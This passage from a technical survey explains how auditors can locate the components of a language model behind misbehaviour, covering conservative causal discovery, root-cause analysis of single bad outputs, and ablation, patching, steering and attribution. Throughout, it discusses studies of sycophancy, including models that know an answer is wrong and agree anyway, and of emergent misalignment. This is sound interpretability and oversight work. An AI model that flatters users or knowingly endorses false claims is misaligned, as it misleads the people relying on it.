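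An earlier variant, conservative PC, handles part of this problem. In *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference*, Ramsey, Spirtes and Zhang (2012) split the faithfulness assumption in two. The first part is that variables joined by an arrow never look independent, and the second is that independences correctly reveal the colliders. They showed that if the first part holds, data can test the second. Conservative PC therefore checks many sets of variables before it labels a variable a collider, and leaves the arrows' directions undecided if the results disagree. In this example the first part fails, so conservative PC still returns the false edge.

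### The m-conservative PC algorithm

Jahn and colleagues' algorithm, m-conservative PC, avoids the error by choosing its tests from a different graph. This graph is undirected and joins two variables if they remain correlated when all the others are fixed. In the example it joins every pair except X₃ and X₄. The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate the undirected graph. Jahn and colleagues do this with a lasso regression of each variable on all the others.
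2. For each pair of variables, list every set of other variables that lies within m steps of one member of the pair in the undirected graph. Test whether the pair is independent with each set fixed.
3. Take the largest p-value for each pair and apply the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure across pairs at level α. Keep an edge between the pairs it selects. For the rest, record each test whose p-value is above the final threshold as an independence.
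4. Orient the edges. Where two unconnected variables share a neighbour, call the neighbour a collider if none of the recorded sets that separate the two contains it, and a non-collider if all of them do. If the sets disagree, mark the three variables as ambiguous and leave the directions open.

The last step also marks orientations as ambiguous if they conflict with one another or would imply a dependence that the tests did not find.

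In the example, X₁ and X₂ are neighbours of X₃ in the undirected graph, so with m = 1 the algorithm tests X₃ and X₄ with X₁ and X₂ fixed and correctly removes the edge between X₃ and X₄. It leaves X₁–X₂, X₂–X₃ and X₂–X₄ undirected, and it misses the true arrows X₁ → X₃ and X₁ → X₄. Jahn and colleagues show that no method could have oriented the remaining edges from these data, because a graph like the one PC returned could produce the same distribution with suitable weights.

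Step 2 works only if the undirected graph keeps variables close together when an arrow joins them. Suppose i causes j, and both cause a third variable k. Fixing k creates a correlation between i and j, as with any collider, and this can cancel the one due to the arrow. Writing A_ji for the weight of the arrow from i to j and v_j for the noise variance of j, the edge disappears from the undirected graph exactly when

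Σ_k A_ki A_kj / v_k = A_ji / v_j

where the sum runs over all the variables that both i and j directly affect. If every noise variance is 1 and the arrow from i to j has a weight of 0.5, a single common effect with weights of 1 and 0.5 is enough to hide it.

The algorithm's faithfulness assumption limits such coincidences. For m = 1, no arrow may be hidden in this way. For larger m, some arrows may be hidden, but no group of m or more hidden arrows may lead out from a single starting variable. Under this assumption, variables joined by an arrow are never more than m steps apart in the undirected graph. The tests for each unconnected pair therefore include one that fixes all the direct causes of the later variable, which always makes the pair independent in a linear SEM without hidden common causes. If m is large enough, the assumption rules nothing out, but the algorithm then has to test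 every possible set.

### The guarantee

Jahn and colleagues prove that the FDR, in Taeb and colleagues' sense, is at most

(Δ + 1)α + p

Here Δ is the largest number of neighbours any variable has in the true graph, and p is the largest probability that step 1 misses an edge of the undirected graph. With Δ = 4, α = 0.02 and p = 0.01, the bound is 5 × 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.11. The bound includes the factor Δ + 1 because one wrong test result can make as many as Δ + 1 edges inconsistent with the true graph.

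Unlike Li and Wang's result, this one holds for any number of records, as long as the p-values are valid. It does not require the tests to detect every real dependence. But the auditor has to supply Δ and p, which are hard to know for a language model. If one component may be connected to 50 others, α must be about 0.0018 to keep the bound at 0.10 with the same p. The theory also assumes a linear model with Gaussian noise, though Jahn and colleagues point out that only the link between faithfulness and the undirected graph depends on this assumption.

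The ambiguous edge directions weaken the guarantee further. The output usually represents several possible graphs, and the theorem bounds the FDR only for the one closest to the truth. An auditor who guesses the undetermined directions may choose a much worse graph.

### Simulations and the light tunnel

To see how often the assumptions fail, Jahn and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear models with ten variables. Ordinary faithfulness failed very often when they judged independence with Fisher's z-test, because the test can't distinguish effects that almost cancel from effects that cancel exactly. Their weaker assumption rarely failed with m = 2.

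They then simulated models with built-in cancellations, including the four-variable one above. With m = 1 and α = 0.1, the new algorithm's false discoveries stayed at essentially zero, while PC, conservative PC and a score-based method all made errors.

The advantage was smaller on ordinary problems. On 100 random models, each with ten variables, an average of three connections per variable and 1,000 records, the new algorithm was competitive with the others at balancing false edges against missed ones. An auditor would therefore choose it for its error guarantee rather than for greater accuracy.

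A test on physical data used the light tunnel, an optical device built for checking causal methods against a known graph. The data had 10,000 records of 11 variables, five of them settings and six sensor readings. Some of the relationships were nonlinear, which violates the assumptions. The algorithm was again competitive but left the directions of many edges undetermined. Jahn and colleagues note that intervening on two of the 11 variables would settle most of these directions, since one intervention on the middle variable of an ambiguous triple is enough to orient it.

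### The cost for a few hundred components

The number of tests in m-conservative PC is at most

n(n − 1)/2 × 2^(dᵐ + 1)

for n variables, where d is the largest number of neighbours any variable has in the undirected graph. The first part counts the pairs, and the second bounds the number of sets to try for each. For 300 components there are 44,850 pairs. With m = 1, the bound grows quickly as the graph gets denser:

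| Neighbours in the undirected graph (d) | Tests, at most |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.4 million |
| 10 | 92 million |
| 16 | 5.9 billion |
| 50 | 10²⁰ |

The undirected graph is usually denser than the causal one because it also joins variables that share an effect. If each component has at most four causal connections, it can have up to 16 undirected ones. Increasing m to 2 with 16 neighbours raises the bound to about 10⁸².

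Orienting the edges can take even longer than the tests, since the time grows exponentially with the number of ambiguous triples. Jahn and colleagues timed the algorithm on a laptop with a limit of 300 seconds. With 25 variables averaging one connection each, nine runs out of ten finished, typically in 0.06 seconds. With an average of five connections each, no runs finished for 25 variables and only one in ten finished for 15.

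Ordinary PC scales better, but it can also need too many tests on dense graphs. By Li and Wang's formula, 300 variables need up to 4 billion tests if the algorithm holds at most two variables fixed in each test, and up to 400 billion if it holds at most three. These figures assume that it never removes an edge. In a sparse graph it removes most edges early and needs far fewer tests, but among densely connected components it may come much closer to the limit.

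More computing power would not solve the problem for a language model. If nearly every component affects nearly every later one, there are few true independences, so most apparent ones will be weak dependences that the tests failed to detect. The resulting graph could have a low FDR and still omit most of the connections.

When the layer order is known, the auditor can regress each component on its predecessors, which takes only one test per pair, or at most 44,850 tests for 300 components. Applying Benjamini-Yekutieli to the p-values of the regression weights limits the FDR of the arrows without the factor of Δ + 1 or the faithfulness assumption. At an FDR of 10%, the k-th smallest p-value must be at most about k × 2 × 10⁻⁷, so the auditor needs strong evidence or many records. The linear model must also hold, and the table must include every common cause.

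The m-conservative algorithm is better suited to about a dozen variables whose order is unknown, such as several behaviour scores that might affect one another. At that size it runs quickly unless the connections are dense. The auditor can use an undirected edge to choose the next experiment.

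## Finding the component that started a single bad output

The methods described so far search for components that cause a misbehaviour across many outputs. An auditor may instead need to explain a single bad answer, and its cause may differ from the usual one.

The first visible difference between a good run and a bad one is not always where the error began. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) compares two prompt formats in a 32-layer language model, one of which leads to a wrong answer. The two runs look similarly uncertain until layer 25, where the first token of the right answer reaches a probability of 22.2% in one run and 0.3% in the other. According to the paper, this doesn't establish whether layer 25 causes the failure or is just the first place where it shows.

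A small example shows how a causal model can help. Suppose an early component affects the score only through a late one:

- early = N₁
- late = 2 × early + N₂
- score = 1.5 × late + N₃

Every noise term has mean 0 and variance 1. The total effects on the score are 3 for the early component and 1.5 for the late one, so the score's variance is 3² + 1.5² + 1² = 12.25. The early component's noise accounts for 9 of this, or 73%, so that component is the natural target for reducing the misbehaviour in general.

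Suppose that in one bad answer the early component is at 0.5, the late one at 7 and the score at 10.7. The late component has a variance of 5, so it is 7/√5 = 3.1 standard deviations from its mean. The score is 10.7/3.5 = 3.1 standard deviations from its mean, so the two look equally unusual.

### Recovering each variable's own noise

The equation X = AX + N rearranges to N = (I − A)X. Multiplying the recorded values by I − A therefore subtracts from each variable whatever its parents explain:

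- early: 0.5
- late: 7 − 2 × 0.5 = 6
- score: 10.7 − 1.5 × 7 = 0.2

Only the late component's noise is far from zero. The score is high because the late component's value is high, and the early component does not explain that value.

*Sample-Specific Root Causal Inference with Latent Variables* (Strobl and Lasko, 2022) uses these noises to calculate each variable's contribution, with the aim of finding what started an individual patient's disease. In a linear model, a variable's contribution is its noise multiplied by its total effect. Here the contributions are 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 for the early component, 1.5 × 6 = 9 for the late one and 0.2 for the score itself, which add up to 10.7. The late component's noise produced 84% of this score, although it accounts for only 18% of the variance across outputs. Setting the early component to zero would have lowered the score only to 9.2.

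A large noise value means that something other than the recorded parents moved the component, such as an unusual feature of the prompt, or that the linear equation fits this input badly. It doesn't mean that the component has broken, because a language model's weights are the same for every prompt.

### Conditional outlier scores

Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues (2019), in *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers*, measure how surprising a value is once the values of its parents are known. Their conditional outlier score is

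S = −log P(a value at least this extreme, given the parents)

In a linear SEM, this is the rarity of the variable's noise. If the noise is Gaussian and both high and low values count as extreme, the example gives:

| | Early | Late | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier score, ignoring parents | 0.5 | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| Outlier score, given parents | 0.5 | 20.0 | 0.2 |

A simpler approach is to blame the most unusual variable. Janzing and colleagues give this some support by proving that if a cause has an outlier score of at least c, the probability that its effect scores c + Δ or more is at most e^(−Δ). An anomaly therefore rarely causes a much rarer one, but it can easily cause one that is slightly rarer. If the score's own noise had been 0.5 instead of 0.2, the score would have looked more unusual than the late component.

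The bound is also an average over many anomalies. Ebtekar, Wang and Janzing (2025), in *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation*, point out that someone who picks a value for its extreme effect can pick one that looks ordinary. A prompt that an attacker has optimised to trigger the misbehaviour could work this way.

*Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers* (Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues, 2022) shows how to divide a target variable's outlier score among its possible causes, but the method needs the causal graph and the equation for every variable.

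### A p-value for one output

When the graph is known, an auditor can test the hypothesis that only one particular variable misbehaved. Orchard, Okati and colleagues (2024), in *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge*, add up the conditional outlier scores of all the other variables. If the total is S and there are n variables, the p-value is

p = e^(−S) × (1 + S + S²/2! + … + S^(n−2)/(n−2)!)

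For the late component, S is 0.66 (roughly 0.5 + 0.2) and p is 0.86. The other two variables were behaving normally, so the data fit the hypothesis well. For the early component and the score, p is below 0.0000001.

These p-values provide a form of error control. If exactly one variable misbehaved, a list of every variable with a p-value above 0.05 will include it at least 95% of the time. The guarantee requires continuous variables and the correct distribution of each variable given its parents.

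That distribution is hardest to estimate at extreme values, where the auditor most needs it. Only about one normal record in 570 has a late component as far from its mean as 7, so the estimate of 0.2 for the score's noise depends on extending the fitted line to where there are few data. Orchard and colleagues' methods avoid this problem by ignoring the parents' values, but their proofs cover only polytrees, which are graphs with at most one route between any two variables, whatever the direction of the arrows. A language model's components are far too densely connected to form a polytree.

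A bad output may also have no single origin. Suppose the early component had been at 2.5, with the late one still at 7 and the score at 10.7. The noises would then be 2.5, 2 and 0.2, and the p-values would be 0.16 for the early component, 0.06 for the late one and 0.005 for the score. The auditor could not rule out either component, and the bad answer might come from two fairly large noises that happened to coincide. Searching thousands of outputs for the worst one is likely to turn up such coincidences, and these p-values don't account for the search.

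### Searching over orderings

The calculations above need the weights, which the auditor can estimate by regression on normal records if they know the layer order. Even without that order, the origin may be identifiable.

*Root cause discovery via permutations and Cholesky decomposition* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2024) assumes a linear structural equation model (SEM) without loops or hidden common causes. The method requires a set of normal records and one anomalous record, in which something has shifted exactly one variable by a fixed amount. The noise terms can have any distribution, including Gaussian.

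Ranking variables by standard deviations from the mean can fail to identify the origin. Adding a direct arrow from the early component to the score, with a weight of −2.5, offsets most of the influence that passes through the late component and reduces the score's variance to 3.5. A large shift in the late component then moves the score by almost twice as many standard deviations as it moves the late component. A later variable can outrank the origin in this way only if another variable affects both and has a route to the later variable that bypasses the origin. It never happens if all the weights are positive.

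Their own method uses the Cholesky factor of the covariance matrix Σ, the matrix L with zeros above the diagonal and positive entries on it for which LLᵀ = Σ. Multiplying the anomalous record, minus the means, by L⁻¹ has a simple interpretation. It regresses each variable on those before it in the chosen ordering, and divides what is left by its standard deviation. In the true causal order, the results are the noises. The original example has six possible orderings:

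| Ordering | Early | Late | Score | Largest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| early, late, score | 0.5 | 6.0 | 0.2 | late | 11 |
| early, score, late | 0.5 | 3.2 | 5.1 | score | 0.61 |
| late, early, score | −5.1 | 3.1 | 0.2 | early | 0.64 |
| late, score, early | −5.1 | 3.1 | 0.2 | early | 0.64 |
| score, early, late | −4.1 | 3.2 | 3.1 | early | 0.30 |
| score, late, early | −5.1 | 0.7 | 3.1 | early | 0.68 |

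The last column measures how far the largest absolute value stands out, as the gap between it and the second-largest, divided by the second-largest. Each variable's final score is its highest ratio, which is 11 for the late component, 0.68 for the early one and 0.61 for the behaviour score.

The method works because of a theorem about the shift without the ordinary noise. The shift produces at least one nonzero value in every ordering, and if it produces exactly one, that value belongs to the origin. This holds even when the data cannot determine the causal order, as with Gaussian noise.

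Twenty variables have about 2 × 10¹⁸ orderings, but Li and colleagues prove that an ordering is good enough if the origin comes after its parents and before everything it affects. Their algorithm therefore puts the ordinary-looking variables first, then one possible origin, then the other unusual-looking variables. It repeats this for each possible origin and for several definitions of "unusual".

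In simulations with about 100 variables and 100 to 300 normal records, the method ranked the true origin higher than simple z-scores did in every setting. It also beat the practical versions of a method that first learns the causal order with LiNGAM.

The real data were gene-expression measurements from 423 people with suspected genetic disorders, 58 of whom had a known or likely disease-causing gene. Because there were 19,736 genes, Li and colleagues had to use a lasso-based version of their method that has no proof. It ranked that gene first for 28 of the 58 patients and in the top 20 for 51. It ranked the gene higher than z-scores did for 30 patients and lower for 10. For one patient, the gene was 3,057th by z-score and first by their method.

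### Multiplying by the inverse covariance

Schkoda and Janzing (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs*, avoid the search altogether. They multiply the anomalous record by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which equals

Σ⁻¹ = (I − A)ᵀ Σ_N⁻¹ (I − A)

The factor (I − A) on the right turns the record into noises. When the noise variances are all 1, the factor on the left then subtracts from each noise the noises of the variable's children, multiplied by the weights on the arrows:

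- early: 0.5 − 2 × 6 = −11.5
- late: 6 − 1.5 × 0.2 = 5.7
- score: 0.2

An auditor can compute these numbers from the covariances alone, without knowing the graph. The numbers are large for the origin and its parents. The early component's recorded value, 0.5, is ordinary, so a large disturbance can't have begun there. Among the variables with large numbers, only the late component is also visibly anomalous, so it is the remaining candidate for the origin.

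The method assumes linear equations, uncorrelated noise terms and a strong disturbance. It also assumes that every equation still holds in the bad output, except at the origin. The method allows several origins and causal loops, but a parent in a loop with an origin stays on the list. If the disturbance starts in an unmeasured variable, the method can at best identify the first measured variables the disturbance reached, and the list may include other variables connected to them.

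Dividing each result by its usual standard deviation and squaring gives the early component a score of 26.5 and the late one 10.0, so the wrong component would rank first without the filter for visibly anomalous variables. In their simulations, Schkoda and Janzing drop a variable only if its squared z-score is below 0.25. The early component's squared z-score is exactly 0.25, so it would stay on the list and rank first. About 62% of ordinary Gaussian values would pass this filter. A stricter filter would remove more parents that did not start the bad output, but might also remove an origin with a mild disturbance.

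In simulations with 50 variables and no loops, the method was about as accurate as Li and colleagues' search. It was more accurate than the search with 100 variables or with loops. With 100 variables, the fastest version of the method took 1.6 seconds, while the search took more than three hours.

Both methods clearly outperformed z-scores on the gene data. On most of the other benchmarks, which included records of faults in cloud-computing systems, they did about as well as ranking variables by how anomalous they looked.

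### Error control for the shortlist

Li and colleagues leave measuring uncertainty to future work, so their ranking has no error guarantee. Schkoda and Janzing propose one. They treat each squared, standardised result as an e-value, because its average is 1 for a variable that is neither an origin nor the parent of one. They then apply a rule meant to limit the false discovery rate.

As printed, the rule selects the first k variables if k times the k-th largest e-value is at least 1/α. It omits the number of variables, which the standard e-BH procedure includes. With 100 Gaussian variables, α = 0.1 and no disturbance, the printed rule would typically select about 70 of them.

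At α = 0.1, the corrected threshold of 100/α is 1,000. A variable would need a result about 32 standard deviations from zero to be selected on its own. Even in the three-variable example, the corrected rule selects nothing at this α. Because the parents of an origin don't count as false discoveries, a list could also meet the false-discovery limit even if most of its variables were parents that aren't origins themselves.

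Ordinary p-values would be more practical. The p-value is the share of normal records in which the same quantity is at least as extreme. With 100 components and an FDR of 10% under Benjamini-Yekutieli, naming a single component would require a p-value of about 0.0002, which takes more than 5,000 normal records. If the quantity is Gaussian across normal records, a value 3.7 standard deviations from the mean would be enough.

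### What an audit would have to measure

No published study appears to have applied these methods to the components of a language model. The auditor would need to record the same components at the same token position for many prompts with acceptable answers and for the one with the bad answer. Schkoda and Janzing's simulations used ten normal records per variable. At that ratio, 300 components would require records from 3,000 acceptable answers. Without these records, attribution can still estimate how much a completion depends on each component, but it does not show which component departed from its usual behaviour.

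The normal records must not contain the fault. Schkoda and Janzing tested this on Train Ticket, a simulated booking service, by mixing the first minute of each failure into the normal data. They measured accuracy as the share of cases in which the true origin was among the top k candidates, averaged over k from 1 to 5. Without the mixing, accuracy ranged from 0.47 to 1.00, depending on the type of fault. With it, the range was 0.01 to 0.22. Therefore, if a model endorses false beliefs in half its answers, no single endorsement is an anomaly, and the earlier methods are needed.

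An auditor can also test the method on faults with a known origin. The auditor adds a fixed amount to one component's activation on a prompt that normally gets a good answer, then records the result. Repeating this for many components and several sizes of disturbance would show how often the method ranks the right component first, and whether a list meant to contain the origin 95% of the time does so.

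## Testing candidates by intervening on the model

A component can pass all the statistical tests described so far and still have no effect on the misbehaviour, because something the auditor didn't record may drive both. An intervention rules this out. Once the auditor sets a component's value, its usual causes no longer influence it, so any change in the output is an effect of the edit. The auditor still has to decide what value to set and on which prompts, and to tell a meaningful effect from the small disturbance that almost any edit produces.

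### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero (zero ablation) or to its average over many prompts (mean ablation). Activation patching instead replaces the activation with the one the same component had on another prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend patching between two similar prompts, because the choice of pair determines what the experiment tests. For example, ablating a head that handles English grammar might stop a model from endorsing a user's mistake just by garbling the answer. But that head probably behaves much the same whether the user names Sydney or Canberra as Australia's capital, so patching between those two prompts would have little effect.

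In the three-variable sycophancy example, suppose two prompts differ only in the user's opinion, and the wrong opinion raises the early component by 2. The late component then rises by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and the score by 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. The auditor runs the model on the wrong-opinion prompt and patches in values from the other one:

- Patching the early component lowers the score by 1.4, the full difference.
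- Patching the late component lowers it by 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8.
- Patching the early component only along its direct arrow to the score lowers it by 0.3 × 2 = 0.6.

The last experiment, path patching, lets the change reach only one chosen target. It measures a direct effect rather than the total effect that ordinary patching measures. The late component accounts for 57% of the difference here, although it only relays the early component's influence.

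For the same reason, patching close to the output can recover almost all of the difference. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports an experiment on the small language model Mamba-130M that patched a late layer at one position, with only one block left before the output. This recovered 97.5% of the difference on one task and 98.4% on another.

Patching can run in either direction. The auditor can replace a component in the misbehaving run and see what disappears, or insert its misbehaving value into a normal run and see what returns. In a linear model both give the same number, but in a nonlinear one they can disagree completely:

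| The misbehaviour occurs if | Replace A in the misbehaving run | Insert A into the normal run |
|---|---|---|
| A and B are both active | it stops | it doesn't start |
| either A or B is active | it continues | it starts |

Replacing a component's activation (ablation) tests whether the component is necessary, and inserting its activation into another run (patching) tests whether it is sufficient. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* reports different results from the two tests in Llama-3.1-70B. Patching 57 heads restored 13.1% of the difference between runs, compared with 0.7% for random heads, but mean ablation of the 57 heads gave no evidence that they were necessary. Backup components may have compensated for the ablated heads.

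An ablation can also easily remove the wrong thing. An attention block joins the outputs of its heads and multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. Zeroing a slice of the product removes part of every head's contribution, so ablating a single head requires zeroing its output before the multiplication. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code and measured its consequences on the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. The effects from the wrong and right versions had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads shared no heads.

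Steering adds a multiple c of a latent's direction d to the activations h while the model writes:

h′ = h + c d

A positive c strengthens the latent and a negative c suppresses it. The auditor samples new answers and has a judge grade them, which suits misbehaviours that appear only in free text. Steering can show that a latent is able to cause the misbehaviour, but not that it caused the original bad answers, because adding a latent by hand might produce bad answers even if it was inactive in all the original ones.

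### Attribution and saturation

Attribution estimates the result of an ablation without running it. Let L be the loss on a completion, which is minus its log-probability. At one token, let a be the activation vector, ā its average over many prompts, and g the gradient of L with respect to a. Mean ablation of a latent with direction d changes the activation along d from a · d to ā · d. Dupre la Tour and Mossing approximate the resulting rise in the loss as the slope times the distance:

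δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

If the slope g · d is −0.4, the latent's level is 3 and its average is 1, then δ = 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. Ablating the latent should multiply the completion's probability by about e^(−0.8), or 0.45. One backward pass gives g, and computing δ for each further latent then takes only two dot products.

The attribution estimate fails when the slope changes between the component's original and ablated activations. Suppose the probability of a sycophantic answer is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the component's activation. At x = 6, the probability is 0.998 and the slope is only 0.0025. If the component's average activation is 0, the estimated change in probability from mean ablation is 0.0025 × (−6) = −0.015. The actual probability falls to 0.5, a change more than 30 times as large. A component with this strong an effect on the behaviour could therefore be ranked near the bottom.

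Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor series. If s is the change in activation, M is the output measure, g is now its gradient and H is its matrix of second derivatives, then

change in M ≈ g · s + ½ sᵀHs

They compute the second term with one extra backward pass, and can also split the change into several steps with a correction at each. In the example:

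| Method | Change in probability |
|---|---|
| attribution | −0.015 |
| attribution with the second term | −0.059 |
| the same in five steps | −0.488 |
| exact ablation | −0.498 |

When the second term is large relative to the first, the estimate may be inaccurate. The ratio of their sizes is 3.0 here, and Zhang and Wang suggest checking components where it exceeds about 0.3. On Pythia-410M, this threshold caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

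Zhang and Wang tested plain attribution on 14 combinations of model and task. Its average error on the five components with the largest true effects was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the combination. One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by patching but 27th by attribution, and the correction moved it up to 12th. A single correction can also overshoot. On one Pythia-410M task, it raised the error from 22% to 47%, while five steps brought it down to 18%.

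An auditor can also use exact measurements to correct the remaining estimates. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) measures a small sample of components exactly and uses the median error to correct the estimates for other components on the same prompt. When a task has many prompts, exact measurements on a few of them show the error that recurs for each component.

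### OpenAI's latent-attribution study

Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied attribution to two misbehaviours. The first was emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer makes it misbehave much more widely. They sampled 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned completions from a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information. The second was the undesirable validation of users' beliefs, for which they used 148 pairs.

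For each pair, they averaged each latent's attribution over the prompt tokens and took the difference between the bad and good completions. They averaged these differences over pairs and kept the 100 latents with the largest averages, out of about two million. Both completions in a pair have the same activations over the prompt, so only the gradients differ.

For comparison, they also took the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a separate aligned one, as in the team's earlier study of fine-tuned models. They steered with the latents on each list, suppressing them in the misaligned model and strengthening them in the aligned one, and had a judge model grade the new completions. For both misbehaviours, the attribution list contained more latents that changed the behaviour, and the average change was larger. Many of the top latents for emergent misalignment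 were also associated with words such as "outrage", "fraudulent" and "hypocrisy".

The "provocative" latent ranked first by attribution in both cases. It also had the strongest effect of any latent on either list when used to steer towards the misbehaviour, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. Because attribution had singled it out before any steering, these figures are not just the result of picking the largest of 200 effects.

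Both figures come from adding this latent to an aligned model, so they are weaker evidence that it caused the original bad answers. Steering with it produced text that GPT-5 described as aggressive and incendiary, which might score badly on almost any test of good behaviour. Suppressing the latent in the misaligned model comes closer to answering the auditor's question. The study compares steering effects with the typical range for random latents, but it reports neither p-values nor a limit on false entries in the list of 100.

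### Matched controls

Almost any ablation does some damage, so an auditor needs to know how much damage ablating a random component would do. Huang measured this with a copying task, in which GPT-2 small sees four words, then the first three again, and must produce the fourth. He ablated each head on 100 examples, chose the five with the largest effects, and measured those five again on another 100. Ablating one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, which cuts a probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 nats for sets of five random heads and 0.051 nats for random heads from the same layers as the chosen ones.

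None of the 1,000 random sets matched the chosen heads, which gives a p-value of (0 + 1)/(1,000 + 1) = 0.001. This shows that the five heads matter more than typical heads, but it leaves other questions open:

- The heads may not be specific to copying. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on arithmetic by 0.139 nats, but the p-value against random heads was 0.078, and it rose to 0.274 in a larger rerun.
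- Zero ablation may produce activations that the model never encountered in training, so some of the damage may come from the unusual input to later layers.
- Huang used only one split of the examples, and the p-value is for the five heads as a group, not for each one.

The choice of measure also matters. GPT-2 small got none of the arithmetic questions right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy, but log-probabilities could still fall. An auditor has the same problem with a misbehaviour that almost never occurs or almost always does.

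*Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) tests specificity directly by comparing the effects of ablating a chosen set of latents and an equally large random set. Ablating the chosen set should affect ungrammatical sentences more than ablating the random set does, but the two ablations should affect grammatical sentences about equally. The baseline run also passes through the autoencoder, so reconstruction errors don't count as effects of the ablation. An auditor of sycophancy could run the same test with false user claims in place of ungrammatical sentences and true claims in place of grammatical ones. Failing to find a difference between the two ablations on true claims is weak evidence that there is none, especially with few prompts. It is better to set the largest acceptable difference in advance and test whether the actual difference is smaller.

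### Are single latents necessary?

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested latents that respond to one word and its variants, because removing such a latent should predictably lower the model's logit for that word. They compared each latent with a random one from the same autoencoder whose typical activation was within a factor of two of its own. Removing the chosen latents did significantly more damage than removing the controls in 178 of 208 layers, after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction across all the layers.

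Each test pooled all the chosen latents in one layer, so the correction limits false claims about layers. Some of the individual latents may still be unnecessary.

The answer also depended on the autoencoder. In Gemma-3-1B, 9 of 26 layers passed with GemmaScope autoencoders and 18 of 25 with BatchTopK ones. With LlamaScope autoencoders, 96% to 98% of the words stayed within twice their earlier rank when Cho and colleagues read out the model's predictions at the same layer. They used LlamaScope only on Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model, so this difference may come from the models rather than the autoencoders. An auditor who finds that a latent is unnecessary should repeat the test with another autoencoder before ruling out the concept it represents.

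### Certifying the size of an effect

Asiaee turns intervention results into confidence intervals for an average over a stated set of prompts and interventions. For patching, the usual measure is recovery:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

The clean run shows the behaviour under study and the corrupted run doesn't. The patched run is the corrupted run with some activations replaced by those from the clean run. Asiaee limits each result to between 0 and 1. If the number of results n is fixed in advance, the simplest 95% interval extends √(ln(40) / (2n)) on either side of the average, so a margin of 0.05 takes about 740 results. If the auditor wants to check after every result and be free to stop at any point, the simplest valid interval needs about 4,200 results for the same margin.

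A method based on betting usually needs far fewer results. To test whether the average recovery could be m, the auditor tracks the capital of an imaginary gambler, who starts with 1 and multiplies it by 1 + λ(Y − m) after each result Y, choosing the stake λ before seeing Y. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore rule out any m for which the capital reaches 20.

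For example, if every result is 0.972 and m is 0.9, the largest stake Asiaee allows, ½, makes the capital grow by 3.6% each time, so it passes 20 after 85 results. In the actual experiment, a set of 13 heads in GPT-2 small had an average recovery of 0.972 on the recipient-naming task. The betting method needed 102 results to certify that the true average was at least 0.90, whereas the simpler method needed 1,875.

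The number of results needed per component grows slowly as more components are tested. A Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error equally among the components, so with 100 components the capital for each has to reach 2,000 instead of 20. In the simplified example, this takes 215 results instead of 85, and for two million components it takes 495.

These certificates apply only to the chosen measure and interventions. Clipping recovery to between 0 and 1 can also make a component with no average effect look useful. If patching a component gives a recovery of 0.5 on half the prompts and −0.5 on the rest, the true average is 0, but the clipped average is 0.25. An auditor looking for small effects should therefore keep the negative values, for example by rescaling recovery from [−1, 1] to [0, 1].

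### What the 18 corrected tests cover

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* comes closest of these studies to an error-controlled test of a misbehaviour, but its Benjamini-Hochberg correction does not cover the choice of heads, which came first. To choose them, the study measured how much the vector each head writes to the residual stream changes between two conditions, once for sycophancy and once for factual lying. It then kept the heads that ranked near the top for both, 13 of 208 in Gemma-2-2B.

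The 18 corrected tests came afterwards. Two of the three interventions, mean ablation and patching, change all the selected heads together. The third removes the sycophancy direction from the residual stream, so its tests give little information about which heads matter.

The study's permutation tests of the selection also show that the two lists share more heads than chance would explain, but this result doesn't validate any individual head. The heads selected also depend on the measure. In Llama-3.1-8B, 21 heads were in the top 32 of both lists when ranked by the size of the vectors they write, but only 3 were in the top 15 of both when ranked by the effect of patching.

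There is still good evidence that some of the selected sets matter. Zeroing the 13 selected heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on factual questions barely changed. These heads therefore suppress sycophancy, and an auditor who assumed they caused it and disabled them would make it worse. In the same model, zeroing the selected heads shifted the logit difference by 3.91, compared with 0.61 for random heads with output weights of similar size. In Mistral-7B the corresponding figures were 0.45 and 0.31, so zeroing any heads with output weights of that size might produce much of the effect.

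### Combining screening and intervention

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 candidate latents and 2,000 prompts. The main options compare as follows:

| Method | Passes through the model | Error control | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on records | 2,000 forward | p-values or knockoffs | correct statistical model, no unrecorded common causes |
| Attribution | 2,000 forward, 2,000 backward | none for the true effects | slope roughly constant over the edit |
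| Exact ablation | about 2 million forward | p-values, e-values or confidence intervals | edited activations stay close to realistic ones |

The auditor could compute p-values for average attributions too, but these would limit errors about the approximation, not about the effects themselves. Exact ablation doesn't require linearity or faithfulness, but the compute it needs grows quickly. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* reports that a full patching sweep over the heads of one model with at least 32 billion parameters takes more than 50 GPU-hours, and models have far more latents than heads.

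Screening first keeps most of the advantages of exact ablation at a fraction of the cost:

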